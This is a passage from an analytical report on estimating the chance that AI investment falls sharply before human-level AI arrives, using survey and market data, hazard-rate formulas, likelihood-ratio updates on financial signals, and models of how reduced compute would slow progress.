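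Bank of America asks fund managers about AI in its monthly survey. In September, 79% of them expected hyperscalers not to cut capital expenditure in 2026, according to 金融界's *美银9月全球基金经理调查* (2026). In October, about 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% didn't, 金融界 reported. García Villarejo (2026) noted in *Los gestores temen una burbuja de IA en 2027* that fund managers were nevertheless buying more technology shares.

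By November, 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, and a record 38% thought companies were investing too much (John, 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*). Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

### Why the figures don't compare

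Different deadlines are the easiest problem to fix. A forecaster can turn each estimate into a hazard rate, like those for the historical booms. If the rate is constant:

rate = −ln(1 − chance) ÷ years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For example, a 39% chance over 1.7 years gives a rate of 0.29 a year. A rate of 0.60 a year means a 45% chance within a year, not 60%, because the rate stops applying once the event has happened. The difference is small when the rate is small, so a rate of 0.07 a year means a 6.8% chance within a year.

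| Estimate | Made in | Event | Deadline | Chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remmelt | 2024 | AI investment and AI shares fall sharply for at least three months | Five years | Over 80% | Over 0.32 |
| *The prospect of an AI winter* | 2023 | Yearly AI investment falls by at least 50% | 2030 | 5% | Under 0.01 |
| Manifold | December 2025 | Large technology shares fall by 15–20% | End of 2026 | 45% | 0.60 |
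| Manifold | April 2026 | News outlets report an AI crash, with a 30% fall for three months | End of 2027 | 39% | 0.29 |
| ClearMarket | June 2026 | The AI bubble bursts | End of 2026 | 21% | 0.41 |

Even when converted to yearly rates, the highest estimate is about eighty times the lowest. The two Manifold markets are mainly about share prices, which fall by 15–30% much more often than an industry's investment does. Their outcomes also depend partly on news reports, and a journalist may call something a crash when spending has only slowed. ClearMarket gives the Polymarket contract's rules a C because they rely on several sources and don't say which one decides if the sources disagree.

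Remmelt's event involves investment, but three months is short enough for a pause to count, and Remmelt doesn't put a number on "large". *The prospect of an AI winter* defines an event much deeper than a pullback but sets no minimum length, so a single bad year followed by a full recovery would count.

The starting level matters too, as Remmelt noted in February 2025. If spending on AI servers and storage fell by 30% from IDC's figure for this year, it would still be more than double its level in 2024, when Remmelt made the first forecast.

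The share of survey respondents who expect an event isn't the probability of that event. Suppose all 169 investors in the November survey thought a hyperscaler had a 55% chance of announcing a cut. They could all say they expected one, and the survey result would be 100%. If they all thought the chance was 45%, the result could be zero.

The change between September and November also looks larger than it was. September's question covered the three and a half months to the end of the year, while November's covered six months. More investors would expect a cut in the longer period even if nothing had happened in between. A cut by one company would fall far short of a pullback. If Meta reduced its spending of around $140 billion by a fifth, worldwide spending would fall by about 3%.

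### The chance that a pullback comes first

None of these figures is the chance of the narrow-payoff scenario, partly because they leave out the arrival of human-level AI. A simple model of two competing events can include it. Let p be the yearly rate of pullbacks and h the yearly rate at which human-level AI arrives, and suppose both stay constant.

The chance that neither event has happened after t years is e^(−(p + h)t), where e is about 2.718. In any short stretch of time, the chance that a pullback comes first is p times the length of that stretch, times the chance that neither event has happened yet. Adding up all the short stretches over T years gives:

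chance that a pullback comes first = p ÷ (p + h) × (1 − e^(−(p + h)T))

The second part of the formula is the chance that at least one of the two events happens within T years. The first part is the fraction of those cases in which the pullback comes first.

Take an illustrative p of 0.15, about twice the rate that history suggests. A forecaster might choose it because lenders and investors have become more cautious this autumn. Without human-level AI, the chance of a pullback within five years would be 53%. With h at 0.10, the calculation is:

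0.15 ÷ 0.25 × (1 − e^(−1.25)) = 0.6 × 0.71 = 43%

The remaining 57% splits almost evenly between cases where human-level AI comes first and cases where neither event happens within five years. If h is 0.30 instead, the chance that a pullback comes first falls to 30%, even though the pullback rate hasn't changed. The next table gives the five-year results for other illustrative rates.

| | h = 0.03 | h = 0.10 | h = 0.30 |
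|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.07 | 28% | 24% | 16% |
| p = 0.15 | 49% | 43% | 30% |
| p = 0.25 | 67% | 59% | 43% |

Forecasts of human-level AI come as dates or probabilities, which the forecaster has to convert into a yearly rate, h. A median date m years away corresponds to a rate of 0.69 ÷ m. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation gives about 0.05 a year, while Legg's 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 gives nearly 1. These two figures refer to different events, and h is among the most uncertain inputs to the calculation.

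The forecaster also has to decide which date counts as the date of a pullback. The natural choice is when yearly spending first falls 30% below its peak, although the two-year condition means nobody can confirm the pullback until later. If spending peaks in year 4 and first falls 30% below that peak in year 6, human-level AI that arrives in year 5 has come before the pullback.

Constant rates simplify the calculation, but most analysts expect spending to rise in 2027 and see more risk from 2028 onwards. Suppose p is 0.02 in the first year and 0.1825 in each of the next four, which adds up to the same total as 0.15 a year for five years. Without human-level AI, the chance of a pullback is still 53%. With h at 0.30, though, the chance that a pullback comes first drops from 30% to 25%, because human-level AI may arrive in the first year, when a pullback is unlikely. A year-by-year calculation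 is therefore better for forecasters who expect the danger to begin in 2028.

### Why one pair of rates misleads

The formula treats p and h as separate, but the same news can change both. If AI stops improving, h falls because human-level AI becomes less likely in any given year, and p rises because investors who were paying for it have a reason to pull out.

*What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes a forecaster on the rising cost of training. At the recent pace, the largest training run would cost $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. If AI hasn't begun to automate the economy by then, the forecaster expects "a bit of an AI winter", or at least slower progress.

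That argument is more about the pace of progress than capital expenditure. Companies might keep buying chips to serve customers even if training costs levelled off. But it explains why someone who thinks human-level AI has a good chance of arriving before 2030 may also expect trouble if it doesn't. The same view can therefore include a high h in one future and a high p in another.

A better calculation uses at least two possible worlds, each with its own rates. In this example, AI progress is fast in one world and stalls in the other. The numbers are made up for illustration.

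| | Fast progress | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 70% | 30% |
| p | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| h | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Chance that a pullback comes first within five years | 16.4% | 67.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 11.5 points | 20.2 points |

The total is about 32%. The stall scenario contributes almost two thirds of that, although its weight is less than a third. A forecaster with these views should therefore spend more time estimating whether AI will stall than refining the rates in the fast world. Each extra 10 percentage points on the probability of a stall adds about 5 points to the total, so a 50% chance of a stall would give 42%.

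The pullback rate in the fast world should still be above zero. Lenders could panic while the technology was doing well, or a government could halt construction because AI was improving too quickly. Someone who thinks governments are likely to intervene might even give the fast world a higher p than the stall.

Averaging the rates of the two worlds gives a p of 0.131 and an h of 0.254. Putting this single pair into the formula gives 29%, 3 points below the two-world result. This error is small given how uncertain the inputs are, but it grows with time. Suppose two years pass with neither a pullback nor human-level AI. This is more likely in a stall, so the weight on a stall rises from 30% to 37%. The chance that a pullback comes first in the following five years is then 35%, but the single pair still gives 29%.

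A more serious mistake is to base each rate on a different scenario. A forecaster who has just read about a slowdown in revenue might choose a p of 0.25, then read about a mathematical proof and choose an h of 0.35. The formula gives about 40%, but together those rates describe a world in which investors are leaving AI just as it nears human level. That could happen, but the estimate shouldn't rest on that scenario alone.

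The rates within each world are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of one event if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. They could estimate the probability of a pullback exactly as this report defines it, which none of the markets above covers. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. One difficulty is that a forecast of what would happen in a stall can be scored only if a stall occurs.

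### How much AI earns when spending falls

The 32% in the example covers every pullback before human-level AI, including those where AI products sell badly. The last step is to estimate how often narrow applications will be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year when spending peaks.

Suppose that means at least $200 billion in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic already earn about half of that, and other companies' sales may cover much of the rest. Revenue would have plenty of time to reach $200 billion if a pullback came in 2029 or 2030, but less if it began next year.

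The chance should again differ between the two worlds. If spending falls while AI is improving quickly, the cause is probably something other than bad products, so the example uses 90%. In a stall, weak sales may be the reason why investors leave, so it uses 75%. The chance of the narrow-payoff scenario is then:

(11.5% × 0.90) + (20.2% × 0.75) = about 25%

The other 6% or so is the chance of a pullback in which revenue was small. This step matters much less than the choice of p and h, as long as the scenario requires only $200 billion of revenue. If it required $500 billion, a forecaster might lower the two chances to 60% and 25%, and the result would fall to 12%.

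The right figure is the chance of large revenue given a pullback. This is lower than the overall chance of large revenue, because companies are less likely to stop building when their products sell well. A forecaster who is 90% sure that AI revenue will pass $200 billion by 2030 should therefore multiply 32% by less than 0.9.

### Changing the definition halfway

The calculation combines several inputs from different people, so it is easy to change the question without noticing. For example, a forecaster might take Manifold's 39% for an AI share price crash as the chance of an investment pullback before 2028. If only half of such crashes come with a pullback, as assumed for the historical bubbles, the chance is about 20%. Even that may be too high for 2028, since British railway companies' spending kept growing for two years after their shares began to fall.

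A forecaster can make the same mistake with human-level AI by borrowing a date for AI that can replace AI researchers. Suppose h is 0.30 for AI that can replace AI researchers and 0.10 for human-level AI. With p at 0.15, using the higher h would give a probability of 30% instead of 43%.

Writing down both definitions before looking up any figures is a cheap protection.

### Multiplying steps as if they were independent

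Many forecasters break an event into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied ten such probabilities to estimate the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
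| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
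| All ten | 0.4% |

The method is valid if each figure is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew this and tried to estimate their figures that way. They assumed, for example, that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world. They also warned that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

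But conditional probabilities are hard to judge, and small errors in them compound when multiplied. By the fifth step, the reader has to imagine AGI that learns faster than people, costs less than $25 an hour and has good robot bodies. Such machines could help build chip factories, so the paper's 46% for that step may be much too low. If the chance of failure at each of the ten steps were half what the paper assumes, the result would be 30 times as high, 12% rather than 0.4%.

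A common cause can have an even larger effect. If ten independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.1%. Suppose instead that progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each step has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen rises to 17%.

The paper's definition includes physical work, while this report's does not. Dropping the fourth step for that reason raises the result only to 0.7%. The paper has no separate step for a fall in AI investment. It gives a 5% chance that a severe depression delays AGI by reducing investment, and its step on chip production covers the difficulty of funding enormous factories. But investors could also abandon AI while the rest of the economy was healthy, so investment is another cause that affects several steps at once.

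It is easy to make the same mistake with the narrow-payoff scenario. In the two-world example, the chance of a pullback within five years is 44% if we ignore human-level AI, and the chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive in that time is 38% if we ignore pullbacks. Multiplying the two gives 17%, about half of the correct 32%.

Part of the difference arises because both a pullback and slow progress are more likely in a stall. Allowing for that raises the 17% to 22%. The rest arises because the calculation requires that human-level AI not arrive at any point in the five years. The scenario requires only that the pullback come first, so a pullback in 2028 counts even if human-level AI arrives in 2030.

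### Forecasters' track records

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that anything those leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

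Todd also found that his own forecasts had been too slow, although people had accused him of believing company hype. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

The revenue forecasts were much closer. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By a conservative estimate, the two companies now bring in about $100 billion a year, so the forecast was at least 10% too low.

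This record is therefore better evidence about h than about p. Someone who relies on superforecasters' dates for human-level AI has reason to raise h, because superforecasters have recently underestimated how fast capabilities would improve. But the faster progress in mathematics didn't come with a comparable surprise in revenue, which investors need. The record is also short, and its forecasts all covered the same boom. If one unexpected improvement in training made many of them too low, their errors are closer to one mistake than to dozens.

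People who predict a crash also have a track record, but it is harder to interpret. Remmelt would probably have lost the bet even if the true chance of a crash had been well above 16.7%. The original forecast of over 80% within five years still has almost three years to run. At a constant rate of 0.32 a year, the chance of no crash in the first two years and a few months was about 50%. The forecast's frequent revisions are better evidence of how much weight it deserves.

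Forecasters who correct for past errors should adjust the inputs, not the final probability. Suppose a forecaster decides that human-level AI is likely to arrive in two thirds of the time experts expect, and so raises h from 0.10 to 0.15. With p at 0.15, the chance that a pullback comes first within five years falls from 43% to 39%. Returning p to its historical rate of 0.07 while leaving h at 0.10 would lower the chance to 24%.

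## Which news should change the estimate

Forecasters can use a likelihood ratio to decide how much a piece of news should change their estimate. The ratio is the chance of seeing the news if a pullback will happen by a set deadline, divided by the chance of seeing it if one won't. News that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the estimate unchanged, however alarming the headline. The examples here use a five-year deadline to match the 30% estimate from past booms.

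### A worked update

Suppose two of the four big American spenders (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta) cut their spending plans by at least 10%. If such cuts would appear within a year in 40% of futures where a pullback is coming and in 10% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 4.

A 30% estimate means that a pullback is coming in 30 of 100 possible futures. If the cuts appear in 12 of those 30 and in 7 of the 70 without a pullback, then 12 of the 19 futures with cuts lead to a pullback, and the estimate rises from 30% to 63%.

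Odds make the calculation quicker:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (30 ÷ 70) × 4 = 1.71

new probability = 1.71 ÷ (1 + 1.71) = 63%

A year without the cuts should lower the estimate to 22%, because the cuts don't happen in 81 of the 100 futures and a pullback is coming in 18 of those 81. A forecaster who reacts to bad news but ignores quiet years will end up with an estimate that is too high.

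News also shouldn't count if the starting estimate already includes it. The 30% comes only from history, so a forecaster can adjust it for this autumn's trouble in the debt markets. But someone who already chose a higher pullback rate because of that trouble would count it twice by adjusting again.

### Share prices as a warning

Share prices fell before spending did in both the British railway boom and the US telecoms boom, so most pullbacks probably follow a fall in share prices. The likelihood ratio for such a fall then depends on how often AI shares fall when no pullback is coming. If they fall sharply in every two-year period before a pullback and in 80% of other two-year periods, the ratio is 1.25, and a sharp fall should raise the estimate only from 30% to 35%. Recent false alarms suggest the ratio is low.

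In January 2025, AI shares fell after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, because investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. The four American companies still increased their spending, from about $62 billion a quarter in 2024 to $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, based on Fitzgerald's figures.

Falling AI use among customers was another warning sign. In *Is the AI bubble about to burst*, Kahn (2025) reported in September that AI use had slipped from 13.5% to about 12% among US companies with more than 250 employees in Census Bureau surveys. Kahn also noted that the hyperscalers' own forecasts included no spending cuts. A year later, the four companies' quarterly spending was 84% higher.

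On 5 June 2026, the Nasdaq fell 4.2% and an index of chip shares fell 10.3%, the index's worst day in more than six years. Axios partly blames the chipmaker Broadcom, which reported very fast growth in AI sales but didn't raise its longer-term forecast. Some lenders still weren't worried. Six days later, Stan reported that a developer had borrowed $1.59 billion for a CoreWeave data centre at 7%, down from 10% in November (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

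The four companies' spending then rose from about $172 billion in the second quarter to $210 billion in the third. It's too early to call June's fall in share prices a false alarm, because the companies had probably ordered much of the equipment they paid for in the third quarter before shares fell.

The largest fall was in China, where the STAR 50, an index of technology companies, lost 40% in less than four months, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment, but the newspaper found no obvious trigger. *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) reports that the index had risen about 75% between April and June. A 40% fall after a 75% rise leaves an index about 5% above where it started, so much of the crash only reversed that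 rise.

Chinese spending is harder to interpret. *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (金融界, 2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, and that both spent much more than a year earlier. But *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba's share, 50.5 billion yuan, was 26% below its spending in the second quarter. Alibaba may also cut its long-term plans, which its chief executive, Wu Yongming, blamed on changing government policies on computing, but he still expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Share prices were falling throughout the third quarter, so the results for the next few quarters will be a better test.

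These cases count against the idea that a crash in AI shares means companies will cut spending within a few quarters. They don't rule out a pullback within five years, since even the five years after DeepSeek's release don't end until January 2030.

### The signals, from strongest to weakest

**Cancelled orders and leases** are the strongest signal because they reduce future spending directly and often cost the buyer money. Companies seldom announce them, so forecasters have to look for signs of them in company accounts. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of obligations that included leases not yet begun. Alphabet's capital expenditure is about $51 billion a quarter, and its commitments shrink as goods arrive, so only a fall much larger than its normal purchases would suggest cancellations.

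One company's cancelled data centre deals can be a misleading sign of a crash. Microsoft's cancellations helped persuade Remmelt to raise the estimated odds of a crash in 2025, but Microsoft now expects to spend $170 billion this year.

**Spending guidance**, the forecast that a company gives its investors, is easier to follow. The four companies' combined guidance for 2026 rose from just over $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July. It slipped to $720–740 billion in October, when Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity. A cut made because customers had stopped asking for capacity would be far more worrying. Early comments about 2027 point to further large increases.

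**Rental prices for AI chips** show whether customers want more computing than owners can supply. In late November, Nvidia's B200 chip rented for $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, while the price of the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices for the older H100 and H200 also rose that week. Old chips normally get cheaper when better ones arrive, so a large fall across several generations at once would be the warning sign.

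The forecaster has to follow the same index throughout. In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Someone who switched from advertised prices to those customers paid would mistake the 22% gap for a fall in prices.

**Revenue growth at AI labs** matters because the spending depends on future sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue has been flat at about $50 billion for two months, though in October the company reportedly expected to reach at least $70 billion by year-end. But Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third, when it was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Flat revenue at OpenAI doesn't mean the whole industry has stalled.

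Quarterly revenue also shows a slowdown late. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion. If its annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, it will report about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter, which would look like 25% growth even though the annualized figure hadn't changed. To reach the break-even revenue in the earlier example by 2030, AI revenue has to grow by at least 61% a year, or about 13% a quarter. Two quarters of slower growth in both labs' combined revenue would be a reasonable warning sign.

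**Borrowing costs of neoclouds** have already reached a worrying level. *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026) reports that a CoreWeave bond paying 9.625% interest yielded more than 16% by early November. Some of the company's bonds have since yielded around 18%. The average yield on risky company bonds was 8.41% in mid-October, the highest in 18 months, according to *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026). However, insuring CoreWeave's debt costs about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, so lenders are much more worried about CoreWeave than about the strongest AI companies.

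**Idle equipment** could lead a company to postpone new orders, but so far the amounts look small. Amazon has roughly $5 billion of racks awaiting deployment, about 6% of what it spent in the third quarter. Sterling notes that nobody outside Amazon knows how many racks are in storage or how long they have waited. Such delays usually come from the power shortage, which Morgan Stanley expects to reach 32 gigawatts in the United States by 2028. Chips that had power but no customers would be a much worse sign, and rental prices would probably fall too.

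**Share prices** should change the estimate least. On 4 December, after the report about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave fell 12%, according to Forlini. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat.

The table gives a warning level for each signal and shows how reaching that level would change a 30% estimate. The levels and ratios are judgements, because no boom has produced enough data to measure them.

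| Signal | Warning level | Reached by early December 2026? | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled orders and leases | Two hyperscalers cancel at least a tenth of their planned purchases | Not known | 6 | 72% |
| Spending guidance | Two of the four companies cut their plans by at least 10% | No | 4 | 63% |
| Chip rental prices | Several generations fall by 30% within a quarter | No sign in late November | 3 | 56% |
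| AI lab revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic together grow by less than 13% a quarter, twice in a row | No | 2 | 46% |
| Neocloud borrowing costs | CoreWeave pays 5 percentage points more than the average risky company for a month | Yes | 1.5 | 39% |
| Idle equipment | One company stores more than it buys in a quarter | No sign at Amazon | 1.3 | 36% |
| Share prices | A major index of AI shares falls 20% from its peak | Yes, in China | 1.2 | 34% |

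CoreWeave's borrowing costs raise the estimate to 39%. But 2026 has almost passed without the 10% cuts in guidance, and in the worked update a year without them multiplies the odds by 0.67. That brings the estimate back to 30%.

### Counting the same news twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each signal adds new information. Suppose lab revenue, neocloud borrowing costs and share prices all reach their warning levels in the same month. Multiplying their ratios gives 3.6, which would raise an estimate of 30% to 61%. But if weak lab revenue worried both lenders and shareholders, the last two signals add little to the first, and the estimate should be closer to 46%.

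The events of 4 December show how hard it can be to separate causes. CoreWeave rents computing to AI labs, so bad news about OpenAI was an obvious reason for its shares to fall. Nvidia's shares could also have fallen because its chief executive had just faced a difficult hearing in the US Senate. A forecaster who already knows about the revenue report learns little more from either fall.

### A stall or a shortage of money

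A pullback can begin because AI stops improving or because builders can't raise money. Chip rental prices and borrowing costs together help tell these two causes apart.

| | Borrowing is cheap | Borrowing is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Rental prices hold up** | The boom continues | Customers want computing that builders can't afford to supply |
| **Rental prices fall** | Builders have supplied too much computing for now | Demand is weak and lenders are leaving |

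CoreWeave currently fits the top right cell. Its third-quarter revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, and customers have signed contracts worth about $132.5 billion, roughly ten times its expected revenue this year. But *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that interest cost $846 million, or 23% of the quarter's revenue. CoreWeave also plans $37–39 billion of capital expenditure this year, almost three times its expected revenue. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company won't take on more debt without collateral for now.

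The hyperscalers are in a much stronger position, but the four companies had $62 billion in cash left after capital expenditure over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. If that figure falls below zero, their spending will depend more on lenders and shareholders, so high borrowing costs should then get a larger likelihood ratio.

OpenAI's troubles are harder to classify. It expects to use up 80% more cash this year than it first planned. It has also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. But a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If OpenAI can spend all of that, it could cover about three years at the $40 billion it expects to use in 2027. Its main problem still seems to be one disappointing model, because customers bought more from Anthropic.

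A stall in AI progress would show up in tests of what AI can do, and at several labs at once. METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. If the longest one didn't even double over the next twelve months, that would be strong evidence of a stall, regardless of share prices. Weak sales alone wouldn't prove a stall, because customers can also spend less when AI gets cheaper or when they find they have bought too much.

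The difference matters because a stall also lowers h, the yearly rate at which human-level AI arrives. The next table compares the chances over five years if p, the yearly pullback rate, rises from 0.15 to 0.25 for either reason.

| | p | h | Pullback comes first | Human-level AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 0.15 | 0.10 | 43% | 29% |
| Shortage of money | 0.25 | 0.10 | 59% | 24% |
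| Stall in capability | 0.25 | 0.03 | 67% | 8% |

A shortage of money barely changes the chance that human-level AI comes first, while a stall cuts it by almost three quarters. The example keeps h at 0.10 during the shortage, which is reasonable if it lasts a few months. If it lasted for years, labs would have fewer new chips for research and training, and h would fall too.

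## How a pullback would affect AI progress

A pullback would probably delay AI progress without ending it. Progress would end only if the world lost its AI chips, its published research and the people who understand both, and a fall in investment would destroy none of these. Each past AI winter was followed by another boom. The longer the delay, the later a forecaster should expect human-level AI.

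Even after a 40% fall from a peak of $1.5 trillion a year, spending would be $900 billion, close to this year's level. AI has improved very quickly on that budget.

### What would stop and what would continue

Companies would not start new data centres, though they would probably finish most of those under construction. The largest training runs would stop growing, because a much larger run usually needs a new site. Labs would hire fewer researchers, and venture capital firms would fund fewer new labs.

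Companies would keep offering products that cover their costs. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue was about $17 billion, so it could keep paying for that much computing without new investors. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the same quarter and would have to cut back.

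Research on algorithms would also continue and would matter more. Shulman pointed out to Patel that a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards, while better software can improve every chip already installed.

How much research a lab could do would depend on the cause of the pullback. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a lab that uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable and 19% to serve customers. If lenders left while customers still wanted AI, the lab might double the customers' share to raise revenue. Without new chips, that would cut research from 64% to 45% of its computing power, a drop of about 30%. If customers left instead, the lab would have plenty of idle chips but less money to rent and run them.

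Governments might keep funding AI for military or strategic reasons. A large state could afford Anthropic's computing bill, which is close to $40 billion a year. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A Chinese state programme could catch up somewhat while American companies cut back, but it would start with about a seventh of their computing power.

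### How much recent progress came from spending

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the most capable at the time, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, and that outsiders had usually overestimated the number. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

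Both statements can be true because the final training run uses only a small part of a lab's computing. If an H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, 10^26 operations cost about $190 million at October's rental price of $2.74 an hour. That is 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. The rest paid for things such as serving customers and running the experiments researchers use to choose algorithms.

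Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes some of Kaplan's evidence. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That stage needs chips too, so the scores show that models can improve without better pretraining, but not that computing power doesn't matter.

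Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two sources of progress. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then fitted this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computing power helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

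On the same scale, the best models improved by 0.55 points a year. With training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 points a year, a little over half of the total.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Two generations of Meta's models imply gains of four or five times a year, a third generation implies 20 times, and the full range runs from no gain to 50 times. The method also counts only training compute, so when a model scores better because it works longer on each question, the gain looks like a better algorithm even though the model needs more chips to answer.

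### Better algorithms need computing power too

Researchers usually have to test an idea on many chips to find out whether it works. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled this by assuming that experiments are the only thing limiting algorithmic progress and that new ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, computing power has to keep growing for algorithms to keep improving at a steady rate.

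In one model, the growth of AI's time horizon is proportional to the growth of computing power used for research and training, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI that can finish a one-month task with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

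Those dates are already outdated, since METR's latest trend reaches a time horizon of one working month in 2027. That trend is also hard to reconcile with the proportional rule. The rule came from a period when time horizons doubled every seven months, and they now double about every 3.6 months. If the rule held strictly, computing power would now be growing almost twice as fast as before. But Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the amount sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Some labs' computing power may have grown faster than the world total, and METR has changed its tasks, so this is an imperfect test of the rule.

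AI's own work on research could explain the difference. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would also have bought more computing power for research as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for this cuts AI's share to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula with two inputs:

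software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and labour includes work done by AI. If a lab lost half its research compute and kept the same labour, its software progress would slow by 27%. It would have to lose almost four fifths of its research compute for progress to slow by half. These slowdowns are much smaller than under the rule from Whitfill and colleagues, partly because people and AI can make up for some of the missing experiments.

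Some algorithms also bring large gains only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, the benefit of such methods would stop growing too. Part of the sixfold yearly gain may therefore have depended on rising budgets. Davidson thinks the effect is small given how AI companies probably measure their progress, but the companies haven't published the data needed to check.

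### A three-year slowdown in numbers

Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The example below uses Emberson's figure of 3.3-fold annual growth in computing power and the sixfold annual gain in efficiency, so effective compute grows about 20-fold a year on the earlier trend. It also assumes that labs' share of the world's chips stays the same and that growth returns to the earlier trend after three years.

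In the first case, computing power stops growing completely. The second is closer to a pullback, with spending 35% below its peak for three years while chips double their performance per dollar every two years. The world's computing power still grows almost fourfold in the second case, because companies keep adding chips and few of the installed ones are old enough to retire. "Half speed" means half as many doublings in the same time, which is about 2.4-fold growth a year instead of sixfold.

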